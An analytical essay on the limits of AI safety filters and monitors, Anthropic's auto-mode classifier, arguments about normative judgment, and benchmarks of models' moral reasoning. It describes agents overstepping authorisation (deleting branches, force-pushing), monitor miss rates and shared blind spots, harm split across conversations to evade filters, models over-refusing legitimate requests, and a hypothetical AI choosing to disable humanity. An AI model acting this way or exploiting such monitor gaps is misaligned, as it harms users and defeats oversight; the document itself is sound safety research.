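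A probe might avoid the problem more directly. Once a model has worked out what a hidden request means, its activations presumably represent the result, and a probe can read them without repeating the work. A probe can therefore use thousands of times less compute than the model without being a weak filter in the theorem's sense. It might still fail to recognise the request, because the activations might look quite different from those in its training examples. Deception probes have often failed on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

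A company could instead use a filter as powerful as the model, and the prompt theorem would then no longer apply. Ball and colleagues ask how anyone would align such a filter, and why a company that had one would still need the untrusted model. One answer is that the two could be good at different things, since a filter only has to recognise harm. They could also make different mistakes, so each would catch some of the other's. But running both might roughly double the cost, and two models trained in similar ways could fail on the same prompts.

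### Intelligence and judgment

In the 2025 paper, Ball and colleagues draw a philosophical conclusion from the theorems, that an aligned system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment". They apply this to the "Scientist AI" proposed by Bengio and colleagues, which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could screen other systems' actions. They object that a Scientist AI weaker than the system it guards can't reliably block harmful prompts, and that people could use an equally capable one instead of the untrusted system.

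The theorems show that screening a system can require as much computation as running it, but they don't support a conclusion about moral judgment. The formal proof for prompts fixes the set of harmful requests in advance, so anyone who recovers the request only has to look it up. The filter fails at recovering the request, before it has anything to judge. With enough computing power, it would catch every one of these prompts using only a crude list of forbidden requests. With too little, it would catch almost none, however good its moral judgment. The output theorem constructs its measure of harm as part of the proof, rather than taking it from anyone's view of what is permissible.

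The published paper is more cautious. Its new title refers to computational barriers, and its abstract and conclusion leave out the claim about judgment. ICLR's online listing still has the old title, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, and the old claim. The published paper concludes that filtering needs access to the model's internals and computing power comparable to the model's. Even this slightly overstates the result, because the proofs show that filters without these can fail, not that filters with them would succeed. Lazar also argues that judgment can't be left to external controls, but his argument doesn't depend on these theorems because it is about what it takes to determine what is permissible.

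### Meaning that no program can settle

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion without cryptography in *LLM Censorship* (2023). They argued that no algorithm can reliably screen programs by what they do. Language models write programs, so this limits what a filter on their answers can achieve.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever erase a disk. If one existed, you could add a disk-erasing final step to any program that doesn't erase anything. The new program would erase the disk exactly when the original finishes, so the checker could tell whether the original finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. Rice's theorem, which Glukhov and colleagues use, extends the argument to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

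*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any text, a perfect filter exists exactly when an algorithm can apply the policy correctly to every text. An algorithm can check any text for banned phrases, but none can determine for every program whether it would ever erase a disk. For policies that no algorithm can apply this way, a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

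These results matter less in practice than they may seem to. Real models have a maximum answer length, so a perfect filter exists in principle as an enormous table with a verdict for every possible answer, even if nobody knows how to fill it in. The results also don't account for how often mistakes occur, and a filter could be wrong about infinitely many texts that nobody will ever write. Amer and colleagues prove that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden answer and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as one likes.

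Attackers, however, look for the rare mistakes. If a share α of uses come from attackers, who succeed with probability σ and do at least λ of damage each time, the expected damage per use is at least

α · σ · λ

Suppose one use in 100,000 is an attack, one attack in 50 succeeds, and each success does $10 million of damage. The expected damage is then $2 per use, however accurate the filter is on average. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that policies state an acceptable error rate for a particular kind of use and attacker.

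They also show that controlling actions can be easier than judging text. A monitor that receives every action before it happens, and can stop it, can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions. It doesn't have to predict whether a program will erase a disk, because it can wait until the program tries. This supports checking an agent's tool calls, but someone has to specify the forbidden actions. That is easy for "delete a folder" but harder for "delete a folder that the user had no authority to delete", which depends on facts that may not appear in the command.

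### The same request from a defender and an attacker

A hospital's security engineer learns of a flaw in its patient records software. She asks a model whether an attacker could exploit the flaw and what an attack would look like, so that she can fix the most urgent problems first. Dual use is a problem here because someone planning to extort money from the hospital could send exactly the same message.

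A text classifier has to give identical messages identical scores. Suppose a company receives 1,000 copies of this request, 990 from defenders and 10 from attackers. It can refuse them all, which fails 990 defenders, or answer them all, which helps 10 attackers. Neither a different threshold nor a larger classifier would separate the two groups. The engineer could add that she works for the hospital, but an attacker could write the same thing.

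Refusing everyone isn't necessarily safe. Amer and colleagues point out that withholding permitted information can cause harm, for example when a security tool leaves out the unfamiliar approach that someone needs to recognise a vulnerability. If the model refuses to help an engineer, the flaw may stay open longer, and an attacker may find it without the model's help.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a more extreme case of missing context, in which the meaning of an answer depends on what its reader knows. If two people have agreed on a private code, an ordinary sentence can mean anything they choose, so any permitted text has a forbidden meaning under some code. A filter that doesn't know which codes the reader has would need to block all text to be sure of blocking every forbidden message.

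Glukhov and colleagues' impossibility proof for output filters is valid, but the standard it applies is unreasonable, since no company promises that its model's answers could never carry a secret meaning. The proof also assumes that the model will follow any instructions for disguising its answer, and those instructions usually have to reach it through the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't apply to systems that examine inputs and outputs together, as exchange classifiers do.

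### Harm spread across several conversations

A harmful project can also consist of harmless parts. Glukhov and colleagues note that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, contains functions that are individually benign. Backup software also encrypts files, for example. If a user asked for each part in a separate conversation, a filter that checked every answer correctly would still not prevent the harm. Glukhov and colleagues argue that in the worst case this defeats any output filter that permits more than one answer, unless something also restricts the requests.

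The user has to know which parts to ask for and how to put them together, which limits the danger. Someone who knows that much about ransomware may gain little from the model except speed. Glukhov and colleagues think the risk has to be assessed case by case. It is probably greater when software can assemble the parts without an expert, and smaller when assembly is the hardest step.

Sometimes intent also becomes clear only across several conversations. Suppose a user asks how a particular water-treatment controller works, a week later which towns use it, and a week after that about a flaw in its software. A journalist or an engineer might ask any of these questions. The three questions together would justify a closer look, but a classifier that processes each conversation separately can't connect them. The coordination among the agents that attacked Hugging Face was hard to detect for much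 the same reason.

### Adding identity and history

Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating these problems as matters of computer security, which has long relied on controlling who can access a system and monitoring what they do. AI companies have moved in that direction. OpenAI reviews accounts for patterns across conversations and gives verified cybersecurity users help that it withholds from ordinary accounts. This tiered access matters to defenders because Astra's standard safeguards block most requests for exploit development, and some people who make them are trying to fix the flaws.

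Verification adds a fact that the classifier didn't have. Suppose 600 of the 990 defenders in the earlier example complete the checks, and one of the 10 attackers gets through with a false or stolen identity. The company answers verified users and refuses everyone else:

| Policy | Defenders helped | Defenders refused | Attackers helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 990 | 0 | 10 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 990 | 0 |
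| Answer verified users only | 600 | 390 | 1 |

These numbers are invented, but no classifier that reads only the message could produce the last row. Verification may also deter some attackers, because they would have to give the company a name that investigators could trace. If the company finds that a verified user has misused the model, it can withdraw that person's access without changing the rules for everyone else.

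The company still has to decide what counts as proof. An employee of a large security firm can show a work email address and a contract. A student, a hobbyist who maintains widely used software, or a researcher in a country with few security firms may have nothing comparable, though any of them might find a serious flaw. They are likely to be overrepresented among the 390 defenders refused. Amer and colleagues argue that people need a way to contest refusals. That would help here, but reviewing appeals takes staff and time.

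Verification and account history also reduce users' privacy. A company can connect three questions asked over three weeks only if it keeps records of them, and OpenAI has agreed with some customers to keep none. A security team may be reluctant to give an outside company a record of its own unpatched flaws, which would be valuable to anyone who stole it. An attacker can also keep any one company's history incomplete by opening a second account or dividing the questions among several companies' models.

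Even perfect verification of someone's identity would not show what they will do. A verified employee can turn against an employer, and an outsider can take over a verified account. Giving verified accounts more permissive access makes both more dangerous, because the model will help with work it would refuse from an ordinary account. Verified accounts therefore still need monitoring.

Verifying users also does not prevent harm they never wanted. The engineer who asked an agent to free disk space would have passed any identity check, but the agent could still have deleted the other team's folder.

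## The argument that every safety control needs normative judgment

When an engineer asks a coding agent to free disk space, something has to judge whether the request covers deleting another team's folder. Lazar argues that safety controls can't avoid such judgments, so he calls it a "category mistake" to expect these controls to be enough.

### Lazar's premises

Lazar defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. The disk-space agent had a reason to delete old files, because the user wanted space, but a stronger reason to leave this folder alone, because another team needed it and had not agreed to its deletion. Normative reasons include moral ones, but they can also come from the law, social norms or a company's rules about shared storage.

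The argument, made in a July 2026 essay, starts from the number of situations a general-purpose agent can meet. Even if only 20 yes-or-no facts could affect whether a deletion is acceptable, they could combine in more than a million ways, too many for anyone to write a separate rule for each.

That alone would not be a serious problem, because one rule, such as "Never delete data that belongs to someone else", can cover many situations. But Lazar's second premise is that any set of instructions will be incomplete and ambiguous, so it will need interpretation. Applying the rule about deletion, for example, requires deciding whether a shared cache belongs to the team that filled it, and whether the agent may delete files whose owner has left the company.

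People could do the interpreting, but Lazar argues that we would lose the benefits of having agents if people had to review everything. Tests by Anthropic suggest that people would also do it badly. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

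The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the engineer. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, which suggests that people pay more attention when decisions are fewer and larger. The study is good evidence against asking people to approve every command, but not against asking them about rare, difficult cases.

Lazar's last premise concerns restricting what an agent can do, or the range of its tasks, until simple rules are enough. For example, a developer could prevent an agent from deleting the wrong folder by not letting it delete anything. Lazar accepts that such restrictions work, but says they would remove much of the agent's value and become harder to impose as agents grow more capable. If we want general agents, and neither written rules nor human reviewers can settle every case, an automated system has to judge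 some cases.

### Two conclusions

The argument's conclusion can be weak or strong. The weak version is that some part of the system, which includes the model, its monitors and the software around them, must make normative judgments. The strong version is that the monitored model itself must make them.

Lazar's premises support the weak conclusion, and he himself says that the need for judgment arises whether the mechanism is internal or external. An agent with no concept of ownership could be paired with a checker that recognises every command that goes beyond the user's request. All of Lazar's premises could then be true even though the monitored model does not make the judgments.

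The charge of a category mistake therefore applies to someone who thinks classifiers, probes and monitors remove the need for judgment, but not to an engineer who wants to put the judgment in the monitor because a monitor is easier to test or replace. OpenAI doesn't seem to make the mistake either, since it treats its checks as an addition to alignment.

Lazar also divides normative competence into two kinds. Analytical competence is the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and so to know which actions they support. Practical competence is the disposition to act accordingly. Someone may know that they should return a lost wallet and keep it anyway, while someone else returns it without being able to explain why. One reader on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, worried most about a model that names the right action in a test but doesn't take it during a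 task when an instruction conflicts with it. Lazar acknowledges that his research has mostly measured analytical competence, although alignment depends more on the practical kind. He calls this focus a bet that studying one will help with the other.

The strong conclusion requires the monitored model to have practical competence, and Lazar's argument about character partly supports it. He thinks moral character consists of knowing right from wrong, being sufficiently disposed to act on that knowledge, and having an outlook coherent enough for both to hold in unfamiliar situations. More general agents will meet more situations unlike those in their training, where existing rules may give little guidance.

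But a monitor will meet the same new situations as the model it monitors. If an agent encounters an unfamiliar kind of shared storage, so does the classifier that checks its commands. The argument shows that whatever does the judging must handle new cases, but not that the monitored model must do the judging. In a reply to another reader, Lazar wrote that coherent character is more likely to come from a model together with its scaffold, the software around it, than from the model alone. His view is closer to the weak conclusion, although he doesn't rule out a model that has such character by itself.

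Lazar also suspects that Claude Code owes some of its success to Anthropic's emphasis on moral reasoning. When he looked for forum posts about getting around unjust rules, OpenAI's Codex simply refused to help. Claude explained its reluctance, which eased when he addressed its concerns. This is one person's experience, and a coding agent can succeed for many other reasons.

Error rates give a simpler reason to want judgment in the model too. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 unauthorised actions and its monitor misses 20% of them, so 200 go ahead. If better judgment in the model halved the number of attempts, only 100 would go ahead at the same miss rate. The example shows that better judgment helps, but it doesn't rule out safety without it. Whether that is possible depends on how good the monitor can become and how much harm people will accept.

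### Who judges in each control

Every control described so far relies on decisions that people made beforehand, and most leave some interpretation to an automated system.

| Control | What people decide beforehand | What the system determines in use |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional classifier | Which content to permit or forbid, and how many false alarms to accept | Whether a text resembles the forbidden content |
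| Policy-reading classifier | The wording of the policy, and the expert labels used in training | What the policy means for this text |
| Probe | How to label the training examples | Whether the activations resemble those of harmful examples |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | What question to ask | Whether the reasoning fits the question's description |
| Auto mode | How to recognise authorisation, and what to trust, block or exempt | Whether the user's request covers this command |

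People do nearly all of the judging for a probe in advance. For example, researchers have to decide whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying. After training, a linear probe only multiplies and adds. It doesn't understand reasons, so it lacks normative competence by Lazar's definition, but it can still stop a harmful answer.

Lazar infers the need for normative competence from the need to automate normative judgment, but a system can sort many cases correctly by reproducing judgments that people have already made. This isn't enough when a new case differs from the old ones. Deception probes, for example, failed on unfamiliar kinds of lies. Understanding reasons may be the best way to handle such cases, but Lazar's premises don't establish that it is the only way.

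In auto mode, users can edit the rules on what to block, but Anthropic wrote the instructions for working out what a command really does and whether the user authorised it. Under these instructions, "can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't authorise the agent to make changes. The instructions are the same for everyone, so a company with strict storage rules still depends on Anthropic's view of what counts as permission.

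Lazar gives the example of a model that needs moral insight to judge when it is supporting a person's thinking and when it is replacing it. In a later essay on Anthropic's meetings with religious leaders, the Cosmos Institute agrees that a model needs this insight to stay on the right side of the line between the two, but objects that having it doesn't settle where the rules should draw that line.

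The company also has to choose a rule for disk space, since a competent classifier could apply one that lets the agent delete anything untouched for a year or one that makes it always ask the owner. Lazar's own standard allows for this choice. He asks whether a judgment is well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range, and doesn't assume that each case has one right answer. Two competent judges could therefore disagree, and someone would have to decide which answer the system enforces.

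### Judgment in the disk-space case

To judge the deletion, a system first needs to know who owns the folder, a fact it may be able to look up. The answer would often be enough to stop the command. The system then has to determine whether "free disk space" covered the folder, which requires interpretation. Sometimes it would also have to consider exceptions. For instance, deleting the folder might be justified if the server were about to fail and the team had a backup.

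Anthropic's incident log contains a similar case. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and tried to delete them. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. A careful colleague would probably have asked which branches the user meant.

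Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. It missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, one agent was asked to clean up a proposed code change and used a force-push, which overwrites the project's recorded history, although the user had not mentioned one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

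Nine misses are a small sample, but they fit Lazar's claim that rules depend on interpretation. The classifier had rules against destructive actions and could recognise them, but it had more trouble determining what the user had agreed to.

Another of Anthropic's tests complicates this. A version of the classifier that received only the agent's commands, without the user's messages, missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The classifier needed to interpret consent mainly to let legitimate work continue. A developer willing to block much of that work could manage with less judgment, the same trade-off Lazar describes for narrower agents.

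### Bans, permissions and sandboxes

People can settle some questions before an agent starts work. Auto mode is meant never to approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The classifier doesn't have to evaluate the user's reasons, because Anthropic has already decided that none would justify approval. A ban on helping people make nerve agents works much the same way.

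Applying a ban can still require context. Uploading code may be routine if it goes to the team's private repository but a leak if it goes to a public one. Anthropic had the system check whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the upload runs. Once someone has decided which destinations to trust, the classifier can rely on a fact instead of guessing. Narrow bans can therefore reduce the need for interpretation if developers find the right facts to check.

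Bans are harder to apply to risks. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) points out that nearly every action has some chance of causing serious harm, so an AI system banned from taking any such chance would be unable to act. A developer could forbid only actions with a risk above a threshold, such as 1%, but that rule gives no guidance when every option exceeds the threshold. Suppose restarting a failing hospital server carries a 5% risk of serious harm and switching it off carries a 40% risk. A 1% threshold rules out both and gives no reason to prefer the restart.

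Lazar argues that a system may need normative judgment even to avoid human extinction, though nobody needs a sophisticated moral theory to know that killing everyone is wrong. The system might have to choose between actions that all carry some risk of extinction, or weigh a tiny chance of an enormous harm against a high chance of an ordinary one.

Most of today's agents can avoid such choices by stopping to ask. Narrow bans work best when stopping is safe and the harm is so serious that almost nobody would want an exception.

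An ordinary permission system would have worked better for the disk-space task, where deleting files was the job. If the server's administrators had allowed the engineer's account to change only that team's folders, the delete command would have failed without any AI model interpreting the request. The administrators would already have made the necessary judgment when they decided who controlled each folder. Some effective controls therefore need no judgment while the agent is running.

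Lazar would presumably call this narrowing the agent, and it does have drawbacks. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need access to the network or the host computer break the isolation. Many users give up restrictions for convenience. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

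Permissions also can't distinguish wanted from unwanted deletions inside the area they allow. An agent confined to the engineer's own folders could delete last month's results, which the engineer still needs. Backups would help more here, because a system depends less on good judgment beforehand when mistakes are easier to undo. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project folder, partly because version control lets users review changes.

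### Recognising reasons without acting on them

A monitor can be useful without good character. For example, it only has to recognise that another team hasn't agreed to a deletion, and ordinary software can then block the command. Developers could therefore try to make the monitor good at analysis and leave the monitored model indifferent to everyone's interests.

Even then, the monitor must be disposed to report what it recognises. If it recognised that the deletion was wrong but approved it anyway, the control would fail. This disposition is much less to require than good character in general, because the monitor performs only one kind of action and developers can test it on cases where they know the answer.

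A more serious limitation is that blocking a bad action doesn't make the agent choose a good one. When auto mode blocks a command, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. An indifferent agent might keep looking for something the classifier would approve. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the agent and turns to the user, or ends the process if no user is available.

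That limit works even if the agent ignores the reasons it receives. But an agent that keeps reaching the limit does little useful work for the user. So a model needs some practical competence to be a good assistant, even if a monitor could keep it safe without any.

### Separating safety from morality

D'Alessandro argues that an AI system can be safe without being moral, or the reverse. He calls a system morally aligned only if rules that plausibly count as moral can be used to evaluate nearly everything it might do and largely guide its behaviour. A safe system is one that doesn't unduly harm or endanger people. An abusive chatbot that only a few researchers can talk to might be safe. A system that tries to maximise total welfare might sacrifice many people if it calculated that others would benefit more.

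Moral theories that emphasise avoiding harm could also lead to disaster. On one common view, reasons against causing harm are much stronger than reasons for providing benefits. Creating a person causes both pain and pleasure, so the view seems to imply that having children is wrong unless the pleasure vastly outweighs the pain. A powerful AI system that accepted this might expect people to use it to help create enormous numbers of people. It could then decide to disable or kill humanity to prevent its own future wrongdoing.

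When the risk of catastrophe is high enough, D'Alessandro would put safety before morality, because people can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction. He adds that we might have strong non-moral reasons to preserve humanity, and that there may be no true moral principles for a system to follow. He also takes seriously Bernard Williams's suggestion that loyalty to our own species could justify resisting even a wise and impartial judge who wanted us gone.

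These are good reasons to have a safety check that doesn't defer to the model's moral views, even if the model is morally competent. But the check still requires normative judgment, because someone has to decide which harms are undue. D'Alessandro leaves that decision to engineers, regulators and ethicists, and discusses only harms so extreme that anyone would call them undue.

Normative judgment is harder to avoid when monitoring ordinary tasks. Deleting a temporary file and deleting another team's data both destroy something, but a safe agent should do only the first. To tell them apart, a monitor has to judge what the user is entitled to authorise and whether the user has done so, though it doesn't need a theory of the good life. People agree so widely about nerve agents and human extinction that a monitor for those dangers can mostly concentrate on recognising them.

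### A separate module for judgment

Some researchers accept that AI systems need normative judgment and want to separate it from the agent. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), object that current agents combine their goals and their norms in a single decision process. This makes it hard to inspect the norms, test them or challenge a particular decision. Their proposed architecture, GRACE, divides each decision into three steps:

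permitted types of action = Moral Module(observations)

proposed action = Decision-Making Module(permitted types of action, observations)

final action = Guard(proposed action, permitted types of action, observations)

The Moral Module uses written reasons, with priorities among them, to determine which types of action are permissible. The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent and chooses the most useful action within those limits. The Guard then blocks the action if it is not of a permitted type. A Moral Advisor, who could be a person or a committee, corrects mistakes by explaining what the system should have done and why.

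The researchers illustrate this with an imaginary AI therapist. It starts with a reason to protect private information and a higher-priority reason to follow the patient's expressed wishes. A patient then writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the Moral Module requires the therapist to protect it, and the therapist does nothing. The advisor explains that the therapist should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the Moral Module adds this as a reason that outranks privacy.

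In the next case, the patient also asks the therapist not to intervene. The reason to report the risk now conflicts with the reason to follow the patient's wishes, and neither has priority. The Moral Module permits both options and leaves the choice to the original agent, which might estimate how serious the danger is. If the agent decides to report the risk, the Guard can check that the number the agent is about to call belongs to an emergency service.

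GRACE shows how developers could move much of the judgment out of the monitored model, which is consistent with the weak conclusion. But in the example, the original agent makes the hardest decision, although its main job is to choose useful actions. A different design could send unresolved conflicts to the advisor, but the advisor might not answer in time to help the patient. The first case also shows that a separate judge can cause harm by preventing the agent from acting.

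Written reasons still need interpretation, because something has to recognise that the patient's message describes a foreseeable harm. In the disk-space case, a reason to protect other teams' data would help only if the system recognised the folder as another team's. GRACE's advantage is that people could see which reason the system had applied and correct it.

The evidence so far consists of scenarios like these and two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues were still building the full system. They planned to measure how reliably it follows norms and how much performance it loses.

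In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) wants the judge to be independent of the company as well as the model, just as the law doesn't let companies employ the people who audit their accounts. Sawaf proposes a layer between an AI system and its users that would check everything passing in either direction. Public authorities would write the rules for this layer, and the company that operates the AI system would not produce, host or maintain the layer.

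Auto mode would fail this test, because Anthropic built both the agent and the classifier. Sawaf objects that however well a company's own checker performs, outsiders have no independent confirmation of its results. This is a strong argument for outside audits but a weaker one against in-house controls, because a company's internal auditors can find real mistakes even if investors also need independent confirmation.

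Independence wouldn't make the judgments easier. An outside layer would still have to decide within seconds whether "free disk space" covered a particular folder, and it might have less information about the company's storage than auto mode does. Sawaf is mainly concerned with who controls the judge, and doesn't test how accurate the proposed layer would be.

### Shared blind spots

Sawaf also argues that when an AI system evaluates itself, the evaluation fails along with the system, because any drift in the model's standards also affects how it judges its own behaviour. A separate monitor from the same developer is less exposed to this problem but may still have it. For example, when Anthropic first described auto mode, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so one Claude model was checking another's actions.

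The classifier caught 83% of the 52 unauthorised actions, which is some evidence that it does not share all of the agent's blind spots. Claude, the agent, had already overstepped in every case, so a classifier with all the same blind spots would have caught none of them.

The two models were doing different jobs, which probably helped. The agent was trying to finish a task, while the classifier had to decide whether the user had authorised the next step. The classifier also didn't receive the agent's explanations. When Anthropic included them, along with the results of earlier commands, the classifier did worse on these cases. The company thinks this may be because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence.

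The reason the classifier missed the other nine is less clear. It may have shared the agent's misunderstanding of what users consent to, or the cases may have been hard for anyone. Researchers could investigate this by giving the same cases to monitors from several developers. If monitors based on Claude missed more of Claude's mistakes than equally capable monitors from other companies did, a shared misunderstanding would be the more likely explanation.

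The 52 cases also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. If the agent, the employees and the reviewers all made the same wrong assumption about what a request allowed, the action would not be in the collection. A monitor from another company might not catch it either, because developers train their models on much of the same text. In the disk-space case, asking the folder's owner would be a more independent check than using a second model, since the owner knows whether the team still needs the data.

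## How well AI systems judge normative matters

A control that must decide whether an instruction to "free disk space" allows deleting another team's folder can only be as good as its judgment. Many recent tests of such judgment come from Lazar's group, the MINT Research Lab at Johns Hopkins University. The lab tests whether a model notices what matters, connects it to reasons, reaches a verdict from those reasons, and judges different cases coherently. Lazar co-wrote most of the studies below and is optimistic about how well models judge single cases, although two of the studies found serious weaknesses.

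### Noticing what matters

The group's first test, *Discerning What Matters* (2025), used only 12 cases. According to Lazar, human judges who didn't know who had written each analysis rated the models' at least as highly as people's. The models lost ground when the researchers added irrelevant detail. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found a similar weakness. Unrelated emotional text could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, according to a summary by Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*

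In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test and got a more favourable result. They had GPT-5.4 write more than 4,500 short stories about moral problems in settings from friendships to public institutions, and kept 1,000. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each story, first on its own and then with a distraction added to it, either an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history.

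Nobody had to decide whether the lists were right, because the researchers only compared each model's two lists. They used software that converts text into numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each feature in one list, they found the closest match in the other, then averaged the results:

similarity = (1/n) · Σ (i = 1 to n) max_j cos(f_i, g_j)

Here f_i is one of the n features in the first list, and g_j is a feature in the second. The cosine, cos, is higher when two features are closer in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. The models' average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated stories. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but Kilov and colleagues conclude that the content stayed much the same. A tiny model did far worse, so the test can detect at least some failures.

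However, an average can hide a single omission. Suppose nine of ten features have a match of 0.88 and the tenth only 0.5, because the other list leaves it out. The average is still 0.84. In the disk-space case, the missing feature could be the most important one, that the folder belongs to another team.

The two distractor studies don't necessarily conflict, because one measured models' judgments and the other measured which features they listed. A model could list the same features after an upsetting story but weigh them differently. That would be a problem for a monitor, because its verdict determines whether an action goes ahead.

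### Reasoning about a dilemma

For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for judging how well a model reasons about 1,000 dilemmas, with about 23 per dilemma. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for an essential point to −3 for a serious fault. The score is meant to be the share of the total weight that a response gets right. If a response makes a point worth 3, misses one worth 2 and avoids a fault worth −3, it gets 6 out of 8, or 75%.

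Lazar puts the best models at around 60–70%. Models did best at avoiding harmful advice, where they met 81.1% of the criteria on average, and worst at explaining how competing considerations fit together, where they met 47.9%. These averages come from the paper's table, but its main text gives 77.5% and 41.5%.

A score of 60–70% may be better than it sounds. To check the criteria, the researchers had experts write high-quality analyses of 30 dilemmas, in about 500 words each. Scored with the same formula, these analyses averaged 53%, and a second set arguing for the opposite conclusions averaged 55%. Models often write more, which gives them more chances to meet criteria, so the comparison doesn't show that they reason better than philosophers. But it suggests that 100% is an unrealistic standard.

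Zhu and Lazar object that the experts and the models had different tasks, since the experts wrote criteria while the models wrote analyses. When they asked three leading models to write criteria too, the models' lists captured 83.6–89.0% of the content of the experts' lists. The same models' ordinary analyses had scored only 68–72%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human rubrics were less general than the benchmark itself required. Rewriting those rubrics raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

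The 89% figure is weaker evidence of good reasoning than it appears. When writing criteria, four small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) captured 81–86% of the experts' content, although their ordinary analyses scored only 54–58%. Scores for writing criteria therefore barely separate strong models from weak ones. They show that models can list many relevant points, which is useful, but a monitor also has to weigh those points.

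### Recognising rules that deserve no compliance

Good judgment also includes knowing when a rule should not apply. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 1,290 invented requests for help getting around rules. In most cases there was a good reason not to follow the rule, such as a landlord's policy that discriminated against families or a rule that an employer had changed retroactively. In the control cases, the rule was fair and a model should refuse to help.

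Across 18 model configurations from seven families, models refused or deflected 75.4% of the requests where the rule did not deserve compliance. They helped with the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of control cases, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

Model families differed greatly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models helped with only 7.7–10.8% of the requests they should have helped with. xAI's Grok-4 helped with 58.0%, but also with 33.5% of the control cases, in which the rule being evaded was fair. Pattison and colleagues call it more permissive rather than more discerning. Its two rates differ by 24.5 percentage points, slightly more than the average of about 20, but a system that helps people evade fair rules in a third of cases would be a poor judge of what is permissible. Claude and Gemini did best, although no model helped in most of the deserving cases while rarely helping in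 the control cases.

In 57.5% of the deserving cases, models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed, but they often refused anyway. This resembles the gap between analytical and practical competence. It could also mean that developers trained the models to be cautious about rule-breaking regardless of what the models conclude about the rule.

Some of the refusals may have been reasonable. Lazar writes that helping posed no prospect of harm in these cases, but the paper's automated check flagged 57.4% of the deserving cases as needing knowledge that could be dangerous in itself. Pattison and colleagues think the check may have flagged too many. Models still refused 59.6% of the requests it did not flag, so dangerous knowledge explains only some of the refusals.

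### Coherence across cases

A monitor that blocks a mild action should not approve a worse version of it. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for a similar inconsistency in models' preferences. They took statements describing outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. In an invented example, the versions might range from a government that tolerates criticism only in private to one that protects it everywhere.

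Models then chose between each version and a fixed alternative 20 times. If p₁ to p₇ are the shares of choices that the seven versions won, a coherent model should satisfy

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

The score is the share of these seven-point curves that never fall. Lazar's essay describes it as the share that violate the rule, but the paper defines it the other way round, so higher is better. The average over 16 configurations was 59.5%. A base model, without assistant training, scored 10.1%. Results for models tested both ways were:

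| Model | Coherent curves without reasoning | Coherent curves with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning made five of the six models more coherent but made GLM-4.5 less so. GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions, so a company choosing a monitor can't assume that the largest available model will give the most consistent verdicts.

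The test is strict because even one small dip makes a curve fail. If each of the six steps between versions independently had a 92% chance of going the right way, about 61% of curves would pass. So a model with an average score is probably right about most steps.

A completely flat curve also passes the test, so a model could score well by making the same choice whatever the version. Opus's average curves were notably flat, and even with reasoning only 58% of its comparisons showed a statistically reliable upward trend. A flat curve can be coherent, because an alternative may be much better or worse than all seven versions, but it gives little evidence that the model responds sensibly to changes.

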